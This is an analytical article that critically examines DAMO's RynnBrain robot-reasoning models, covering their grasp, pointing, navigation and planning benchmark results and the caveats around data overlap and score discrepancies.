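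The affordance result is the most awkward for DAMO because the best model is RynnBrain's base model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. DAMO's training lowered the score by 4.0 points at this size but raised it by 7.7 points at the 8B size. The training examples for affordances ask for a single point, whereas ShareRobot's answers are boxes. Training on points may have made the larger model worse at drawing boxes, but that wouldn't explain why the smaller one improved.

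RoboBrain 2.0's lead on movement paths is less surprising, since Ji and colleagues trained its predecessor on ShareRobot. But the 7B version of RoboBrain 2.0 has the highest path error among the smaller models, 0.55, which is more than twice that of the 32B version. DAMO didn't mark either figure as its own reproduction. Model size alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, and different test settings may have contributed.

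### What low grasp scores mean in practice

If the grasp scores are percentages of correct answers, RynnBrain-8B gets about one in four right on Cornell-Grasp and one in seven on VMRD-Grasp. Dedicated grasp detectors, which are much smaller networks trained only for this task, have scored above 90 per cent on Cornell since the late 2010s. These detectors are usually trained on other images from the same dataset, while DAMO doesn't list Cornell among RynnBrain's training data, and DAMO's scoring may be stricter. Even so, on this evidence a dedicated detector is the better choice for positioning a gripper.

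The answer format also makes the task harder. Five numbers are enough to describe a tilted rectangle (two for its centre, two for its size and one for its angle), and a detector can predict them directly. RynnBrain has to write eight numbers, one after another, and a mistake in any of them can distort the shape.

A robot can still pick things up with RynnBrain's help, because it doesn't have to use the rectangles. Dang and colleagues built RynnBrain-VLA from RynnBrain-2B, which scores only 20.9 on Cornell-Grasp and 13.0 on VMRD-Grasp. In 30 trials with bread, bowls and a mixture of objects, RynnBrain-VLA picked something up in 24 and picked up the correct object in 23. It had learned to grasp from recordings of people operating the arm by remote control, so the coordinates in its instructions only had to show it what to pick up.

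These trials also show that coordinates help only if the VLA can use them. DAMO fine-tuned π0.5 for the test and gave it the same form of instruction, with coordinates, but its gripper touched the correct object first in only 17 of the 30 trials. A VLA built from Qwen3-VL touched the correct object first every time but picked it up in only 18 trials. RynnBrain-VLA picked it up in five more, a difference that could easily be chance.

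A sensible design would therefore let a model like RynnBrain choose the object and the part to hold, and leave the exact grip to a detector or a VLA. *RynnBrain 1.1* replaces the rectangle with a contact point and an angle, which fits this design because another program has to work out the depth, the direction of approach and how far to open the gripper, and keep the arm from hitting anything. DAMO shows examples of the new model finding the handle of a mug and adjusting its answer when the mug is upside down. But it reports no scores for this skill because there is no standard way to measure it, so readers can't tell how much better the new model is at grasping than the old one.

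## The benchmark that DAMO built itself

DAMO built RynnBrain-Bench to test whether a model can find objects it saw earlier in a video. The public pointing benchmarks in DAMO's tables can't test this, because they show the model a single picture. A robot often has to act on something that is no longer in front of it. For example, a robot that has turned towards the sink and is asked to close the coffee maker's lid has to find the machine in its earlier video before it can point to the handle.

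Dang and colleagues built the benchmark from first-person videos that DAMO had collected indoors. It has 3,616 clips, averaging about 160 frames each, and 12,000 open-ended questions covering 21 abilities in four groups. AI models helped draft the questions, and annotators corrected and cross-checked them over several rounds.

| Group | Parts with their own score | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
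| Objects | Object | Describe an object marked in the video, or count objects |
| Space | Spatial | Judge sizes, distances, positions, directions and turns |
| Grounding | Grounding | Choose a frame and draw a box around an object |
| Pointing | Area, Affordance, Trajectory | Choose a frame and mark a free space, a point to touch or a path |

In the first two groups, the question can contain coordinates. One of DAMO's examples asks what an object is made of, identifying it only as a box from (637, 653) to (912, 956) in frame 0, and the answer is leather. In grounding questions, the model is given a description in words and has to answer with a box. Some of these questions describe the object directly. Others describe a situation, such as needing something warm to wear at the dining table, and the model has to work out which object would help.

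### Choosing the frame, then the place

One of DAMO's example instructions for an affordance point is "Push the drawer of the nightstand." The benchmark's prompt requires the model to choose a frame and then give one point on the 0 to 1000 scale. In this example, RynnBrain outputs frame 2 and the point (630, 602).

The scoring program first checks whether the annotators marked a correct point in frame 2. If they did, it measures the distance from the model's answer to the nearest marked point. If that point is (600, 642), the answer is off by 0.03 of the picture's width and 0.04 of its height. This gives a distance of 0.05, which an exponential formula converts to a score of 0.95.

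Suppose the model gives the same point but chooses frame 9, when the camera has turned to the window. In that frame, (630, 602) might be on the curtain, and a robot that acted on the answer would push the curtain. The answer scores zero because frame 9 has no marked drawer from which to measure a distance.

The rule can be unfair, because a good answer in frame 3 scores zero if the drawer is visible there but the annotators marked it only in frame 2. But this doesn't seem to happen often in the Affordance part. Pelican-VL-7B, one of the weaker models in most of DAMO's tests, scored 81.4 there. Since wrong frames score zero, it must have chosen an accepted frame at least 81 per cent of the time. Either the annotators accepted many frames per question, or the right frame was easy to find.

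When the frame is correct, the affordance formula is lenient. A model that always pointed at the middle of the picture would score about 69 if the correct points were spread evenly across it. Even the worst possible miss, with the correct point in one corner and the model's point in the opposite corner, would score 24.

### RynnBrain-8B against Cosmos-Reason2-8B

In tests by Dang and colleagues, RynnBrain-8B leads on all six parts of the benchmark, but its margin ranges from half a point to 34 points.

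| Part | RynnBrain-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Difference | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Object | 71.2 | 37.2 | 34.0 | 41.8 |
| Spatial | 59.9 | 31.4 | 28.5 | 35.0 |
| Grounding | 81.6 | 60.0 | 21.6 | 62.8 |
| Area | 56.2 | 37.6 | 18.6 | 30.0 |
| Affordance | 90.4 | 83.9 | 6.5 | 82.9 |
| Trajectory | 64.5 | 64.0 | 0.5 | 63.4 |

RynnBrain-8B leads NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 by more on Object and Spatial than on any public benchmark in the report. Most of the difference comes from DAMO's training. On Object, for example, RynnBrain scored 29.4 points above the base model that both companies used, while Cosmos-Reason2 scored 4.6 below it.

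The affordance gap is larger than it looks, because the lenient formula compresses the scores. If both models always chose an accepted frame, scores of 90.4 and 83.9 would mean typical errors of about 10 and 18 per cent of the picture.

On Trajectory, RynnBrain-8B is only 1.1 points above its base model, and the smaller RynnBrain-2B beats it with 66.6. RynnBrain-8B and its base model were also practically level on ShareRobot's path test, which uses different pictures, so DAMO's general training probably taught the 8B model little about movement paths.

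*RynnBrain 1.1* reports that Cosmos 3 Nano, a newer NVIDIA model, scores 72.9 on Grounding and 52.0 on Area, much closer to RynnBrain-8B than Cosmos-Reason2 was. Its 67.9 on Trajectory is higher than RynnBrain-8B's score, but it is still more than 30 points behind on Object and Spatial.

One possible reason is the way these questions refer to objects. DAMO's prompts for the two parts don't explain the coordinate scale. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a model that read the leather object's coordinates as pixels would look well to the left of it and might correctly describe something else. Misreading the scale is unlikely to be Cosmos-Reason2's main problem, because its Grounding score shows that it can use the 0 to 1000 scale. It could still have trouble with questions that identify an object by a frame number and a box, a format RynnBrain saw many times in training.

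### Why some rivals score zero on Grounding

RoboBrain 2.0 32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.0 on Grounding. Several other models scored close to zero, yet most of them did well on Affordance, which also requires a frame and a location.

| Model | Grounding | Affordance |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoboBrain 2.0 32B | 0.0 | 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 48.7 |
| Pelican-VL-7B | 3.5 | 81.4 |
| Pelican-VL-72B | 10.8 | 87.3 |
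| GPT-5.2 | 11.2 | 83.3 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 7B | 18.6 | 73.5 |

RoboBrain 2.0 32B could clearly handle frame numbers. To score 76.1 on Affordance, it must have chosen an accepted frame at least 76 per cent of the time and written coordinates that the program could read.

Grounding is stricter, since a box must overlap the correct one by more than half, with no partial credit. That would explain a low score but doesn't easily explain a zero, because even a model that draws sloppy boxes should sometimes succeed on large objects like a bed or a fridge. The smaller RoboBrain model also did better than the larger one, which would be strange if the test were simply too hard.

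DAMO's prompts suggest a better explanation. The prompts for Area, Affordance and Trajectory all specify coordinates from 0 to 1000. The Grounding prompt specifies tags, a frame number and two corners, but not the scale. A model that answered in pixels would fail almost every time, as on the grasp tests. For instance, the correct box for a mug in the middle of a 1,920-pixel-wide frame might run from 500 to 600 horizontally, which is 960 to 1,152 in pixels. On DAMO's scale, the pixel box would start near the right edge of the picture and extend beyond it.

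This isn't certain, because some questions might state the scale themselves. DAMO could settle this by publishing the models' replies, or by adding one sentence to the prompt and rerunning the test. Until then, the zeros are poor evidence that these models can't find objects in video. In DAMO's July results, GPT 5.4 still scored only 24.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.3.

### RynnBrain-CoP: reasoning with coordinates

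RynnBrain-CoP-8B, short for "chain of point", is the version of RynnBrain-8B that adds a frame number and coordinates when its written reasoning mentions an object or an area.

In one example from Dang and colleagues, the instruction is to lift the patterned pillow on the far left of a sofa. The model marks the sofa with four points in frame 7, identifies two patterned pillows, and selects the left one with a box from (213, 185) to (480, 489). After reasoning that a soft object is best grasped by its main body, it answers with the point (347, 369) in frame 7, well inside the box.

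Written reasoning can stop matching the picture, for example by referring to an object that isn't there. Coordinates are meant to prevent this by tying each step to something visible. However, DAMO's own examples show that the coordinates can fail to match the objects. The model marks the "two" pillows with a single box, the same one it gives for the left pillow. In the chopsticks example, the path starts 52 units to the right of the box the model drew around them.

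DAMO trained this version in two stages. In the first, RynnBrain learned to imitate written reasoning for existing examples. A much larger Qwen model wrote the reasoning, and annotators checked it and added the coordinates. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 30,000 examples. RynnBrain wrote five answers to each question and a program scored them. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

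RynnBrain-CoP-8B averaged 73.8 on Affordance, Area and Trajectory. The general-purpose RynnBrain-8B averaged 70.4 on the same three parts, so the additional training raised the average by about three points. Most of the gain came from Trajectory, which rose from 64.5 to 71.2. Area rose from 56.2 to 59.6, and Affordance stayed the same.

The results don't establish that reasoning with coordinates works better than reasoning in text alone, although Dang and colleagues take them as proof of it. The text-only rivals are different models with different training. The reinforcement learning also rewarded RynnBrain-CoP's area and path answers using the benchmark's own scoring formulas, which could raise its scores whatever form the reasoning took. A fair test would train RynnBrain-8B on the same examples with the coordinates removed from the reasoning. The newer RynnBrain 1.1-9B gets nearly the same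 result without a separate chain-of-point stage, averaging 73.4 on the three parts.

### Two sets of scores for Gemini 3 Pro

Dang and colleagues claim "superior performance across all evaluated metrics" for RynnBrain-CoP-8B, but whether it beat Gemini 3 Pro depends on which of their tables one uses.

| Part | RynnBrain-CoP-8B | Gemini 3 Pro, thinking on | Gemini 3 Pro, main table |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
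| Affordance | 90.3 | 83.9 | 86.0 |
| Area | 59.6 | 50.7 | 61.5 |
| Trajectory | 71.2 | 60.6 | 72.0 |
| Average | 73.8 | 65.1 | 73.2 |

In the table for reasoning models, where DAMO ran every rival with its thinking mode on, RynnBrain-CoP leads on all three parts and by 8.7 points on average. Using Gemini's scores from the main table instead shrinks the average lead to about half a point and puts Gemini ahead on Area and Trajectory. The report doesn't mention the discrepancy between Gemini's scores in the two tables.

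Thinking may have made Gemini worse at these tasks. It didn't seem to help the Qwen models, since Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking averages 41.3, while the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B averages 58.8. But GPT-5.2 has identical scores in both tables, so DAMO probably ran it once and used the results twice. If thinking was on in that run, the main table includes at least one model with thinking, and something other than thinking may have changed between Gemini's two runs.

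Either way, Gemini's higher scores are better for judging whether RynnBrain-CoP is the best model at these tasks, because a user could run Gemini in whichever way works best. DAMO kept those scores in *RynnBrain 1.1*. By those scores, RynnBrain-CoP-8B is roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro, which is still a good result for an eight-billion-parameter model that anyone can download.

The July report also raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores on the other three parts without explanation, from 44.6 to 58.4 on Object, 29.0 to 38.5 on Spatial and 59.2 to 62.1 on Grounding. With the newer score, RynnBrain-30B-A3B's lead on Object would fall from 28.7 points to 14.9. A 10-point lead over a closed model on this benchmark could therefore disappear if DAMO ran the test differently.

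### How much the benchmark can show

RynnBrain-Bench tests whether a model can search a whole video and then mark an exact place in it, which a mobile robot has to do constantly. Dang and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks asked about objects named in words or for points in a single frame, and they found none that required this. They also released the benchmark publicly, so other laboratories can check its questions and rerun the tests.

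However, DAMO made much of RynnBrain's training data in the same way. Both the benchmark and the training set use first-person indoor videos that DAMO collected, and they share an annotation process. The training set includes collections with the same names as all six parts of the benchmark. In their account of the benchmark, Dang and colleagues don't say whether its videos show different homes from those in the training set. Even if the homes are different, RynnBrain was trained on the same kinds of question about the same kind of footage.

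DAMO also trained RynnBrain on the answer format. One of the training prompts for locating objects has the same formatting instruction as the Grounding test, word for word, so RynnBrain would use the right scale even if the prompt didn't specify it.

The smallest model's results suggest that this familiarity raises scores considerably. RynnBrain-2B scores 70.7 on Object, at least 17 points more than any of the larger rivals in the February tables, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It trails Gemini 3 Pro by 15 points on MMSI-Bench, whose questions came from another group, and by 28 on ERQA. Its lead on Object is more likely to come from familiarity with DAMO's way of asking questions than from a much better understanding of household objects.

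There may also be a copying error in the July tables. Cosmos-Reason2-32B has the same scores as the 8B version, down to the decimal, on Grounding, Area, Affordance and Trajectory. Two models of such different sizes are unlikely to match on four tests by chance, so the larger model's figures are best ignored.

Results from another laboratory would help, but the published RynnBrain-Bench scores appear to come only from DAMO's own papers, and even DAMO's July report has none for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. DAMO's later paper on its newest model, *RynnUnify* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), leaves RynnBrain-Bench out of its main comparison of embodied understanding and introduces two more DAMO benchmarks, one for planning with generated video and one for predicting what a scene will look like after an action.

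## Planning and navigation tests

DAMO ran its navigation and long planning tests on RynnBrain-Nav and RynnBrain-Plan, which had further training, rather than on the general-purpose models that produced most of the scores discussed so far. Dang and colleagues give no results on these tests for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 or Cosmos-Reason2, so the scores are not evidence that RynnBrain surpassed either model, whether or not navigation is among the 16 benchmarks. The scores do help show whether RynnBrain is a better starting point for a specialised robot model than the Qwen3-VL model it was built on.

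### Following directions in a simulated building

R2R-CE and RxR-CE use 3D scans of real buildings from the Matterport3D collection. A simulator called Habitat places a virtual robot in one and produces the pictures its camera would take. The robot has written directions but no map. RynnBrain-Nav's only sensor input is the camera pictures, and at each step it can move forward 30 centimetres, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or stop.

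In one R2R-CE example from Dang and colleagues, the robot must go through a door, cross an overpass and "wait on the white circular rug". RxR-CE directions are longer. One of DAMO's examples has more than 200 words and leads through a bedroom, between a chair and a coffee table, and down a winding staircase to a circular design on the floor.

RxR-CE is harder in other ways too. Its routes are not always the shortest way to the goal, so a robot that guesses the destination and heads straight for it can stray from the route. According to *SC²-WM* (2026), the robot also has a radius of 18 centimetres, compared with 10 in R2R-CE, and can't slide along a wall after bumping into it, which R2R-CE allows.

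DAMO used the "val-unseen" part of each benchmark, which takes place in buildings that are not in the training data. For R2R-CE, this part has 1,839 episodes. For RxR-CE, *Verify then Steer* (2026) gives 11,006 episodes in three languages, while *GlanceNav* (2026) uses only the 3,669 English ones. Dang and colleagues don't specify which set they used. They also describe only 15-degree turns, although *MATCH* (2026) gives 30 degrees as the RxR-CE setting. Smaller turns would make it easier to line up with a doorway, so small differences between RxR-CE scores from different papers need some caution.

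### One episode scored by hand

Suppose the directions are to go down the hall, turn left and stop at the coffee maker. The correct route is 6 metres down the hall and 3 metres after the turn.

In run A, the robot goes 1.5 metres too far down the hall, comes back, makes the turn and stops 1.5 metres short of the coffee maker, having travelled 10.5 metres. In run B, the robot follows the route perfectly but stops 4.5 metres past the coffee maker.

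| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Navigation error | 1.5 m | 4.5 m |
| Success | Yes | No |
| Oracle success | Yes | Yes |
| SPL | 0.86 | 0 |
| nDTW | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Navigation error is the distance between the robot and the goal when an episode ends. The episode is a success if the robot stops within 3 metres of the goal. Oracle success requires only that the robot came within 3 metres at some point, as if someone who knew the goal had told it when to stop.

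SPL (success weighted by path length) is zero for a failed run. For a successful run, it is the length of the shortest route divided by the distance the robot travelled, capped at 1, so Run A gets 9 ÷ 10.5 = 0.86.

Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW) compares the whole path with the reference route. It matches points on the two paths in order, as the Fréchet distance does, but adds up the gaps instead of taking the largest. With a point every 1.5 metres, run A has a gap of 1.5 metres where it overshot the turn and another at the end, for a total of 3 metres. The usual formula divides this total by the number of reference points times 3 metres, here 7 × 3 = 21, and takes the exponential of the negative of the result, which gives 0.87. Run B failed, but it still scores 0.65, with gaps of 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres after passing the goal.

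The 3-metre limit is loose for a robot that has to perform a task when it arrives. Run A counts as a success, but few robot arms could reach the coffee maker from where the robot stopped.

### RynnBrain-Nav's results

Dang and colleagues compare RynnBrain-Nav-8B with 13 earlier systems. StreamVLN, like RynnBrain-Nav, uses a single camera. ETPNav and ScaleVLN also have a panoramic view, depth measurements and odometry (a record of the robot's own movement).

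| System | R2R-CE success | Oracle success | SPL | Error (m) | RxR-CE success | SPL | nDTW | Error (m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RynnBrain-Nav-8B | 58.6 | 71.6 | 49.6 | 4.92 | 56.1 | 49.6 | 59.6 | 6.20 |
| StreamVLN | 56.9 | 64.2 | 51.9 | 4.98 | 52.9 | 46.0 | 61.9 | 6.22 |
| ETPNav | 57.0 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 4.71 | 54.7 | 44.8 | 61.9 | 5.64 |
| ScaleVLN | 55.0 | – | 51.0 | 4.80 | – | – | – | – |

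RynnBrain-Nav has the highest success rate on both R2R-CE and RxR-CE, even though it uses only one camera. On R2R-CE, it leads StreamVLN by about 31 episodes, but two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about three times in ten. Its 3.2-point lead on RxR-CE is very unlikely to be due to chance, even if DAMO used only the English episodes.

The text of the technical report overstates some of the other results. Dang and colleagues call the R2R-CE SPL of 49.6 second best, but StreamVLN and ScaleVLN both scored higher. They also call the navigation error of 4.92 metres the lowest, but ETPNav and ScaleVLN stopped closer to the goal on average. Both statements would be correct if limited to single-camera systems. For RxR-CE, the text again gives an error of 4.92 metres and calls it the lowest, but the figure in the table is 6.20, which is higher than ETPNav's 5.64.

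### Reaching the goal without stopping

RynnBrain-Nav came within 3 metres of the goal in 71.6 per cent of R2R-CE episodes but succeeded in only 58.6 per cent. In about 240 episodes, the robot got close enough but still failed, as in run B. Dang and colleagues conclude that the model finds its way well but doesn't stop precisely enough. StreamVLN's gap between the two rates is much smaller, at 7.3 points, so RynnBrain-Nav loses most of its lead over StreamVLN in the last few metres.

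Some of that oracle success may come from wandering. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful runs, which is 85 per cent for RynnBrain-Nav and 91 per cent for StreamVLN. RynnBrain-Nav therefore takes less direct routes, at least when it succeeds, and a robot that covers more ground is more likely to pass near the goal by luck.

Qwen-VLA, a model that both navigates and controls robot arms, has the same stopping problem as DAMO's model. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports 69.0 per cent oracle success but 57.5 per cent success on R2R-CE. The model's success rate on RxR-CE is 59.6 per cent, 3.5 points above RynnBrain-Nav's.

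### Did DAMO's general training help?

DAMO also fine-tuned RynnBrain and Qwen3-VL on the same navigation data at three model sizes, and RynnBrain had higher success rates and SPL at every size. At 2B, it led by 7.2 points in success rate and 7.6 in SPL. Since only the starting model differs, this is much better evidence that DAMO's general training helps than a comparison with StreamVLN, which differs in many ways. The datasets listed for general training include no route-following set, so training on other spatial tasks seems to have improved navigation.

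The larger RynnBrain-30B-A3B did not beat the 8B model in this test, perhaps because so few of its parameters are active at once.

This comparison left out a later stage of training called DAgger, in which a model navigates by itself and then learns the correct action for each place it reached, including those it reached by mistake. A model that has only copied perfect routes gets little practice at recovering from a wrong turn. The first round of DAgger raised RynnBrain-Nav's success rate from 50.6 to 56.4 per cent and the second to 58.5, while a third hardly helped. Dang and colleagues don't report the same rounds for Qwen3-VL, so it isn't clear how much of RynnBrain's advantage would remain if both models had this training.

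The July report, *RynnBrain 1.1*, has no navigation results, but it includes a similar comparison using robot arms. DAMO trained one VLA from RynnBrain 1.1 and another from a Qwen model, using the same demonstrations and settings. Over three tasks, such as pouring wine into a glass, the RynnBrain version completed 86.7 per cent of its 60 trials and the Qwen version 60.0 per cent. That difference is too large to be due to chance and supports using RynnBrain as a starting point, though DAMO again ran the test itself.

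### Navigation scores since February

*PoseVLN* (2026) reports that the organisers of the official test for these benchmarks retired its server in January 2026 and recommended val-unseen for new comparisons. This makes newer results fairly easy to compare with RynnBrain-Nav's. PoseVLN reached 64.6 per cent success on R2R-CE and 62.0 per cent on RxR-CE, about six points above RynnBrain-Nav on each.

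Other systems have scored higher still, clearly breaking DAMO's record on R2R-CE and RxR-CE. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) lists at least ten R2R-CE success rates above 65 per cent. The best entry has 88 per cent on R2R-CE and 90 per cent on RxR-CE, apparently on a selected sample of episodes. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) reports 81.0 per cent for its system on 100 randomly chosen English episodes from RxR-CE. A sample that small has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and English episodes alone may be easier than the full set, but neither is likely to explain a 25-point lead over RynnBrain-Nav.

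### Plans that a person carried out

In DAMO's planning tests, a person did the work of the robot arm. RynnBrain-Plan received the instruction and a picture of the table, then wrote the next step, with coordinates for the object and the place to hold it. The person carried out that step with a hand-held gripper, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). The model then received a new picture and wrote another step, with the earlier steps still in the conversation.

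Having a person carry out the plan separates planning errors from movement errors. If a robot fails to put a fork beside a plate, the plan may have been wrong or the gripper may have slipped, but a person rarely drops a fork. A person can also correct for slightly inaccurate coordinates, though, because it is usually obvious which fork the coordinates indicate. The test therefore measures the choice and order of steps better than it measures pointing accuracy.

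There were four tasks at three levels of difficulty.

| Task | Easy version | What the hard version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Object Classification | Sort fruit into rows by type | Place the rows on either side of a mug; leave the fruit in a bowl alone |
| Desk Organization | Put thin pens in a holder, line up thick pens by colour, clear rubbish | Another colour of pen; used paper cups to clear |
| Distribute Tableware | Share tableware among three people | A fourth person; each cup on its owner's right |
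| Table Bussing | Clear a table with two forks, two pens, a plate and a pen holder | Another plate, two cups, some rubbish and a bin |

DAMO collected 100 expert demonstrations of each of the first three tasks for training, and none of Table Bussing. It ran every model five times on each version. Trained annotators scored each run by the percentage of subtasks completed by the end.

RynnBrain-Plan-30B-A3B did better than Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B in every setting except the medium version of Distribute Tableware. On the hard version of Desk Organization, it scored 75, while the other two models scored close to zero. On the hard version of Table Bussing, it scored 100, compared with about 60 for Gemini 3 Pro and less than 10 for Qwen3-VL-30B.

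### Why this was not an even contest

RynnBrain-Plan was trained on 300 demonstrations of how DAMO wanted these jobs done, and there is no sign that the rivals were trained on any. Besides planning, demonstrations teach a model how large a step should be, how to describe it and what counts as finished. Without them, Gemini might lose marks for asking the person to pick up two pens at once, even if its plan was otherwise sensible.

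Table Bussing is meant to test whether the planning carries over to a new task, but it partly overlaps with the training demonstrations. Those for Desk Organization include putting pens in a holder and clearing rubbish, and those for Distribute Tableware include handling cups. The instruction is only to "bus the table", so a model has to choose what to do with the pens, and RynnBrain-Plan had already learned DAMO's preferred choice from the demonstrations.

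A better test would be to fine-tune Qwen3-VL on the same 300 demonstrations, as DAMO did for navigation. Any remaining lead would then come from RynnBrain's general training. Running the general-purpose RynnBrain-30B-A3B without the demonstrations would also help, because it would then be tested under the same conditions as Gemini. Dang and colleagues report neither result.

### The effect of keeping a history

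DAMO compared two ways of training its own planner. It trained the multi-turn version on whole conversations, in which each step follows the record of earlier ones, and the single-turn version on separate examples without that record. Each cell below gives the easy, medium and hard scores.

| Task | 8B, single-turn | 30B, single-turn | 8B, multi-turn | 30B, multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Object Classification | 72 / 20 / 0 | 75 / 30 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 75 | 85 / 91 / 62 |
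| Desk Organization | 60 / 0 / 0 | 58 / 10 / 0 | 100 / 41 / 55 | 84 / 92 / 75 |
| Distribute Tableware | 34 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 / 0 | 92 / 61 / 78 | 95 / 62 / 75 |
| Table Bussing | 90 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 71 / 30 | 100 / 90 / 100 |

Multi-turn training raises the 8B model's average score across all 12 settings from 23 to 75 and the 30B model's from 25 to 84. Five runs per setting are enough to establish differences this large. Dang and colleagues conclude that the single-turn models lose track of the task without a record of their past actions.

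It is surprising that the single-turn models fail so completely, because a picture of the table shows much of the progress, such as which pens are already in the holder. But it doesn't show a decision the model made earlier and hasn't finished carrying out, such as which fruit should go to the left of the mug. The models may also have had trouble recognising when a job was finished.

On hard Table Bussing, both single-turn versions of RynnBrain-Plan scored zero, while Gemini scored about 60. RynnBrain's general training wasn't enough to beat Gemini there without the multi-turn demonstrations, and even with them, the 8B model scored only 30.

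The 8B and 30B models score almost equally on the tasks they trained for, averaging 78 and 80. On Table Bussing, which they had not trained for, they average 67 and 97. This fits DAMO's conclusion that the larger model generalises better, but a single new task is weak evidence.

DAMO has not published results from this test for its newer models. *RynnBrain 1.1* includes no results for plans carried out by people. Zhu and colleagues built a 200-task planning benchmark for RynnUnify, but its tasks require the model to generate a video or series of pictures, which RynnBrain can't do.

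### Planning scores from other laboratories

*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests RynnBrain 1.1-9B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B on four benchmarks. The scores come from outside both DAMO and NVIDIA, but they are for RynnBrain's July successor rather than the February model.

| Benchmark | RynnBrain 1.1-9B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Best model tested |
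|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Causal-Plan-Bench | 37.4 | 34.5 | 33.2 | 45.3, Causal Planner |
| EgoPlan-Bench2 | 44.3 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 49.4, Seed2.1 Pro |
| RoboVQA | 60.3 | 54.8 | 58.6 | 66.8, GPT-6 Astra |
| Cosmos-Reason | 57.8 | 66.8 | 58.7 | 68.2, GPT-6 Astra |

Lu and colleagues built Causal-Plan-Bench themselves. Its 1,200 questions cover four aspects of planning. With the coffee maker, for example, a model might have to say whether the lid is open so that the pod can go in, what will change when the robot closes the lid, which steps have to come first, or what the robot should do if the pod falls on the floor. The first two kinds are multiple-choice, and a language model grades the answers to the others. RynnBrain 1.1 is slightly ahead of Cosmos-Reason2 on all four, with its largest lead, 4.9 points, on recovering from problems. Both are far below the human experts, who scored 87.

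RynnBrain 1.1 leads Cosmos-Reason2 by 5.1 points on EgoPlan-Bench2, in which a model watches first-person video and chooses the next action. It has a similar lead on RoboVQA, a set of questions about robots and people doing long tasks, but DAMO included RoboVQA data in RynnBrain's training. Cosmos-Reason2 is 9 points ahead on Cosmos-Reason, a benchmark NVIDIA made for an earlier model in the same line. Their averages across the three benchmarks are almost level, at 54.1 for RynnBrain and 53.6 for Cosmos-Reason2.

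The scores can't show whether DAMO's training improved planning, because RynnBrain 1.1-9B starts from Qwen3.5-9B, which Lu and colleagues didn't test. Comparing RynnBrain with Qwen3-VL-8B mixes the effect of the training with that of a newer base model. Cosmos-Reason2 does start from Qwen3-VL-8B, and it scores lower than that base model on EgoPlan-Bench2 and RoboVQA.

Lu and colleagues give no scores for any version of Gemini Robotics-ER. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on planning and other robot skills, none of which are in the launch claim.

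RoboBench is still useful here because Luo and colleagues also ran it without the images. On long plans, GPT-5.4 averaged 73.7 from the text alone and 70.9 with the images, while people scored 54.5. A model can evidently write a high-scoring plan without seeing the scene. Causal-Plan-Bench is less open to this problem, since removing the images lowered three models' scores by 17 to 22 points. DAMO's test with the hand-held gripper should be even harder to pass without images, because the person can only move objects that are on the table.

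## How RynnBrain compares with Cosmos-Reason2

In tests by Dang and colleagues, RynnBrain-8B scored higher than NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-8B on 19 of 20 embodied benchmarks. The exception was QAEgo4D, one of the 14 public benchmarks in the set. RynnBrain-8B also led on six of the eight tests of general image and video understanding, by 1.2 to 6.2 points, and trailed by 2 points or less on the other two, RealWorldQA and VideoMME.

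RynnBrain also leads in later tests by NVIDIA, the maker of Cosmos-Reason2, but by much less than in DAMO's. For *Cosmos 3* (2026), the report on its next family of models, NVIDIA ran the 8B versions of both models on 17 robotics benchmarks, 11 of which are also in DAMO's tables. RynnBrain-8B leads on nine of those 11, and its average lead across all 11 is 8.8 points, compared with 16.0 in DAMO's tests.

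### Wide leads and near ties

The table groups DAMO's results by the size of RynnBrain-8B's lead in points.

| Lead | Public benchmarks | DAMO's own benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20 | RefSpatial-Bench 26.1 | Object 34.0, Spatial 28.5, Grounding 21.6 |
| 10 to 20 | Open-X VQA 19.0, VSI-Bench 17.3, EgoTaskQA 16.8, RoboSpatial 14.1, MindCube 12.7 | Area 18.6 |
| 5 to 10 | Cornell-Grasp 8.5, MMSI-Bench 8.3, ShareRobot-Affordance 7.6, EgoTextVQA 5.1 | Affordance 6.5 |
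| Near ties | ERQA 0.8, VMRD-Grasp 0.4, ShareRobot-Trajectory (0.01 in distance) | Trajectory 0.5 |
| Behind | QAEgo4D −3.0 | None |

RynnBrain leads Cosmos-Reason2 by at least 5 points on 15 benchmarks. On four others, it leads by less than a point, or less than a hundredth of the image. Its median lead is 8.4 points on the public benchmarks and 20.1 points on the six that DAMO built.

Most of RynnBrain's wide leads are on tests of what is in a scene and where it is. Three of the four near ties are on tests of how a gripper should move or close, and the fourth, ERQA, includes many questions about actions. Cornell-Grasp is an exception, but overall RynnBrain seems to have a much clearer advantage in understanding a scene than in predicting movement.

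### Two ways of training the same base model

RynnBrain-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B both started from Qwen3-VL-8B, so comparing them is largely a comparison of two ways to train it further. On the 13 public benchmarks scored from 0 to 100, RynnBrain averages 8.1 points higher than the base model, while Cosmos-Reason2 averages 2.2 points lower. These averages are rough because some of the base model's scores probably come from tests run by other teams.

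NVIDIA trained Cosmos-Reason2 mostly for video analysis and physical common sense, meaning an understanding of how objects behave. The training data include IntPhys, which has videos of possible and impossible events, and CLEVRER, which has questions about what caused simulated objects to collide. In March 2026, NVIDIA added video of driving, cities and factories, as well as VideoPhy2, in which a model judges whether a generated video obeys the laws of physics.

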